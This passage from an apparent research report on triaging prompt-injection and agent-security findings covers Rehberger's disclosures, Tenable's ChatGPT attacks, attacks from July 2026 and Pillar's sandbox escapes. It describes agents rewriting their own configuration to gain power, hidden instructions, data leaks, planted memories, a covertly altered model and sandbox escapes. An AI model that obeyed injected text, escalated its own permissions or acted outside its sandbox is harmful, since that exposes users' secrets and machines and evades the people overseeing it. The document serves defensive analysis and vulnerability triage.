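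| OpenHands | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cursor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Manus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft (GitHub Copilot) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No single vendor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 29 |

The "other" column contains two agents that could expose a computer to the internet, two products with weak or missing access controls, and a demonstration of an AI virus. Nearly all the titles state the effect. One of the Devin titles does not, so the table uses Willison's summary of that post, where he says attackers could run commands.

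A leak from ChatGPT was published first and the takeover of Kiro 26th, but this order doesn't reflect urgency. Data leaks are the most common kind of these findings, but takeovers are the most damaging, because an attacker who can run code on a programmer's computer can usually steal its secrets too.

The findings can also be ordered by root cause. Amp, GitHub Copilot and Kiro all let the agent give itself more power by changing its own settings. A rule that only a person may change those settings would deal with three of the eight takeovers. Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer leaked data because some commands ran without the user's approval, and the takeover of Amazon Q Developer had the same cause. A company that assigned leaks to one engineer and takeovers to another might therefore have both working on the same problem.

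AWS's repairs followed root causes more closely than effects. Its bulletin covers four of Rehberger's posts, with three kinds of effect, but AWS needed only three releases, all of which fixed the problem by requiring a person's confirmation. The release of 17 July dealt with both the takeover of Amazon Q Developer and the invisible instructions, which AWS treated as a way to disguise the same commands. The release of 29 July extended the requirement to two commands that could leak data. If AWS had reviewed every pre-approved command for the 17 July release, it might have closed the leak 12 days earlier.

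Each way of grouping also leaves something out. A table of effects doesn't show how long an attack lasts, so one of the Windsurf leaks, which persists in the agent's memory, counts the same as a leak that happens once. The table also separates flaws that are worse together. Invisible instructions do no damage by themselves, so a triager grading them alone might leave them until last. But in Google's Jules, an attacker could combine them with a data leak or a takeover, and a programmer reading the text would see nothing suspicious.

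Grouping findings by vendor hides flaws in shared components. Riley Goodside discovered the problem of invisible text in ChatGPT, and OpenAI fixed it. In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Rehberger writes that OpenAI seems to be the only vendor that blocks such text in the model or its API, which protects every product built on it. Amp and Amazon Q Developer remove the text in their own software instead. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* notes that many other agents are still susceptible. If each vendor looks only at its own row of the table, they may all fail to ask the model's developer for the one fix that would help them all.

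The number of posts can also differ from the number of flaws. The main Windsurf post describes two separate ways for data to leak. But Rehberger split his work on Devin into three posts, and Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* gives the same report date, 6 April, as the post before it.

### Tenable's findings and the attacks of July 2026

In November 2025 the security company Tenable published seven "vulnerabilities and attack techniques" in ChatGPT. Unlike Rehberger's findings, which were spread over a dozen vendors, these all concern one product. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes three ways to get an injection to the model and one way to defeat OpenAI's check on links, which is meant to keep private data from leaving. Of the other three techniques, one carries the injection from the isolated model that reads web pages to the main model, one hides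 it from the user, and one stores it in memory. Tenable combined the techniques into four complete attacks.

Three of the four complete attacks depend on the flaw in the link check, including both that steal private data. It would be a sensible place to start repairs, although the remaining attack, which manipulates ChatGPT's answer, would still work. If OpenAI's staff had graded the seven findings separately, this flaw might have looked minor, since it harms nobody until an injection uses it. Rehberger had also described a gap in this check in his first post in August. Both gaps came from sites that the check trusted, so that trust was probably the root cause.

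Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws. Tenable had done most of its research on GPT-4o, and several of the attacks still worked after OpenAI launched GPT-5.

The four attacks on AI agents that appeared within about ten days in July 2026 are not a batch, because four teams worked on them separately. They are also very different, as The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) makes clear:

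- Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read private mail and documents.
- A group of researchers planted false memories in an agent by email, and succeeded in more than half of their attempts.
- Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep secretly trained an open model to write insecure code. It took about an hour and cost less than £75.
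- PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found that 931 of them had changed within six weeks.

Only the planted memory is clearly a case of prompt injection. The forged click is a conventional software flaw, the insecure code came from tampering with the model's training, and the connector study measured a risk without demonstrating an attack. The Next Web argues that in all four cases the model behaves properly and the failure lies in what surrounds it. That doesn't fit the Semgrep case, in which the model itself was the problem.

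The count soon became less reliable as others repeated it. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) says that four teams had shipped working exploits against agents in use, and that the attack always entered through content the agent read. But its list of the four counts one finding twice, as Claude for Chrome and as the forged click, and leaves out the altered model.

On 20 July, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) introduced seven posts by Pillar Security about the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The team had spent several months finding ways for an agent to affect the computer outside its sandbox. One post covers three products, so the seven posts describe nine combinations of product and flaw. Cohen and colleagues group the flaws into four types of failure. Four of the posts describe the same type, in which the agent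 writes a file it is allowed to write and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acts on it.

Cursor has the most to repair of any product, since it features in four posts. If its engineers group the findings by type of failure, they could start with the files that outside programs trust, which would address three of the four. One of the two findings in Google's Antigravity involves the same weakness. Google praised the Antigravity reports for their "exceptional quality" but lowered the priority of both findings because it judged them difficult to exploit. OpenAI patched one of the Codex flaws and paid a bounty for it as a high-severity bug.

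A single case is a poor basis for judging how quickly a vendor fixes flaws. Anthropic fixed the Claude Code leak in 11 days, but Adversa AI notes that the forged click still worked on 7 July 2026, 47 days after Manifold reported it. Cursor fixed the flaws that Pillar found, but the security company Mindgard says in *Cursor 0day* that it published an unfixed flaw in the same product after getting no response.

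### How triage teams handle volume

No vendor had to deal with more than four of Rehberger's posts. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Gabriel Nitu, who triages bounty reports at the software company Splunk, estimates that a report takes two or three hours, and a complex one five or six. Four complex reports would occupy one person for about three days. Triage teams struggle because these reports join an already long queue. Microsoft's monthly update for July 2026 fixed 621 listed flaws, only four of them in Copilot, according to Forkast.

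#### Filtering

Many of the reports in the queue are worthless. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, says it has seen a sharp increase in reports with no demonstrated impact. Some include no working demonstration, some describe attacks that fail under scrutiny, and others concern problems that GitHub's rules already exclude. GitHub attributes part of the growth in submissions to AI, which has made security research easier to start.

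GitHub lets researchers use AI if they check the results. It now requires a working demonstration and asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce the problem, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. Long AI-written background sections slow its staff down because they make the finding harder to spot. GitHub may close a report in an excluded category as "Not Applicable", which can lower the researcher's reputation score on HackerOne. If a low-risk report leads to a fix, the researcher gets GitHub merchandise instead of money.

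Other programmes have closed or paused after receiving too many poor or automated reports. Nitu reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its paid bounty, Superthread closed its programme, and Winston AI suspended its public one. He doesn't claim that AI caused the whole increase in these reports.

Requiring a demonstration removes reports that nobody has checked, but GitHub also filters reports by who is responsible. If a user chooses to give an AI tool untrusted content and it contains an injection, GitHub generally holds the user responsible for the result. This rule could exclude a large part of the Month of AI Bugs, in which programmers typically asked an agent to examine a file or web page that turned out to be malicious. The rule is hard to apply to invisible instructions, because users can't judge text they can't see. GitHub wants reports of ways around a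 real security control, but only if the victim did not have to trust malicious content. The flaw in its own Copilot, which Microsoft rated as serious and patched, bypassed the approval step but still required the victim to process malicious content.

#### Routing and duplicates

A report that passes the filter has to reach someone who can fix the flaw. For the email assistant, that might be the engineer who sets permissions, the company that supplies the model, or the maker of the connected calendar. Rehberger's trouble with Amazon Q Developer arose at this step because AWS had not added its AI products to its reporting system.

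Staff then look for duplicates. At Splunk, two reports are duplicates only if they share both a root cause and the operation the attacker reaches. For example, Tenable reported a flaw to Windsurf in the autumn of 2025 and suggested that the agent should need the user's approval before using a particular web-reading tool (Tenable, 2025). Rehberger had recommended the same change to the same tool in May, so the two reports are duplicates under Splunk's rule. A second leak in Rehberger's post, which used images, is not a duplicate because it involves a different operation.

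A researcher can't always know whether her report is a duplicate. Microsoft was already tracking the Copilot flaw internally when Rehberger reported it, according to Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability*. Willison notes that another researcher, Elad Beber, had independently reported the flaw in Anthropic's file tool.

Duplicate reports require no new repairs, but they suggest how easy a flaw is to find. If several people independently find the same flaw within a few months, an attacker can probably find it too. A triager who closes the later reports should therefore consider raising the urgency of the original.

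Merging reports too readily is also risky. If staff had treated every way around OpenAI's link check as one flaw, they might have closed Tenable's report because they had already fixed the gap that Rehberger found. Splunk's process requires proof that a report is a duplicate and leaves the case open if the evidence is incomplete.

#### Triage with AI

Nitu has built AI tools to do much of this work. They compare a report with the product's code and documentation, check it for duplicates, collect evidence and propose a verdict. A person can change the verdict, and people still decide on bounties and write to researchers. He reports that the tools were up to 20 times faster than manual triage in his own tests, but he gives no average speedup or error rate. He says he found and corrected wrong verdicts during two months of testing, and that the earlier patterns of error had disappeared by the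 end.

Reports about prompt injection are particularly dangerous for a triage model because each may contain working attack text. Nitu's tools treat a report, its attachments and any linked pages as evidence that can't alter the procedure or decide the verdict. As with any agent, checks outside the model have to back up this rule. The tools also handle at most three reports per session, which makes it easier to notice when details from one report leak into another.

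### What a count of findings measures

Rehberger's list has four posts about Windsurf and one about Cursor, but he may not have spent the same time on each, so the counts don't measure how weak each product was. Testing also costs money, and the title of one post mentions the $500 he spent on Devin. An agent he never tested has no posts at all. He also used Claude and ChatGPT to look for weaknesses in the products' code, and such help can lengthen a researcher's list even if the products haven't become any weaker.

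Popular products attract more testers. Cursor had one post in Rehberger's series and appeared in four of Pillar's seven a year later. Its security may have declined, or it may have drawn more attention, and the counts alone can't show which.

Counting CVEs instead of posts doesn't solve the problem, because one weakness can receive two numbers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54132* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes how Cursor versions before 1.3 could leak data through their display of diagrams. Two months later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) described the same leak through the same feature in versions up to 1.6. The two entries classify the weakness under different types, neither of which is CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for prompt injection.

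More often, a real flaw gets no CVE number. *BadVibes* (2026), a Black Hat presentation, summarises tests of one class of flaw on coding agents. For 11 of the products, it lists 21 reports but at most five CVEs. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes companies that paid researchers for reporting flaws but didn't tell the public about them. A researcher quoted by SecurityWeek says Anthropic silently patched a way around Claude Code's network restrictions. A vendor that publishes every flaw can therefore look worse than one that publishes none.

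Many findings can also come from a single cause. In October 2025 OX Security contacted Cursor and Windsurf about 94 known vulnerabilities in the outdated browser software inside their editors. The count reflects how long the vendors had delayed an update, not how easily anyone could manipulate their models.

Comparisons are fairer if a tester tries the same idea on every product. In the *BadVibes* summary, Claude Code and Kiro each have four reports and Codex has one. Even these counts depend on how long the researchers kept looking after their first success. The share of products in which an idea works at all depends less on search time. Zenity's attack on browsers worked in five out of five.

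The overlap between independent testers can say more than either tester's total. Suppose two researchers examine the email assistant separately, and one finds 20 flaws and the other 15. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two such samples with a simple formula:

Estimated total = first count × second count ÷ number in common

If 12 flaws are on both lists, the estimate is 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. The researchers have found 23 different flaws between them, so few should remain. If only three are on both lists, they have found 32 different flaws, but the estimate rises to 100. The formula assumes that the two worked independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Researchers read one another's posts and try the same ideas, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Vendors are best placed to calculate it, since they see duplicates that the public doesn't.

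Repeated findings can also suggest that a repair was incomplete. According to Adversa AI, researchers at Intezer showed in July 2026 that a web page could make Kiro change its own configuration and start an attacker's software. AWS fixed the flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-10591. Rehberger had reported a year earlier that Kiro could reconfigure itself, and AWS had responded by requiring confirmation in Kiro's Supervised mode, which is not the default. Read together rather than counted separately, the two reports suggest that the first repair left the root cause in place for most users.
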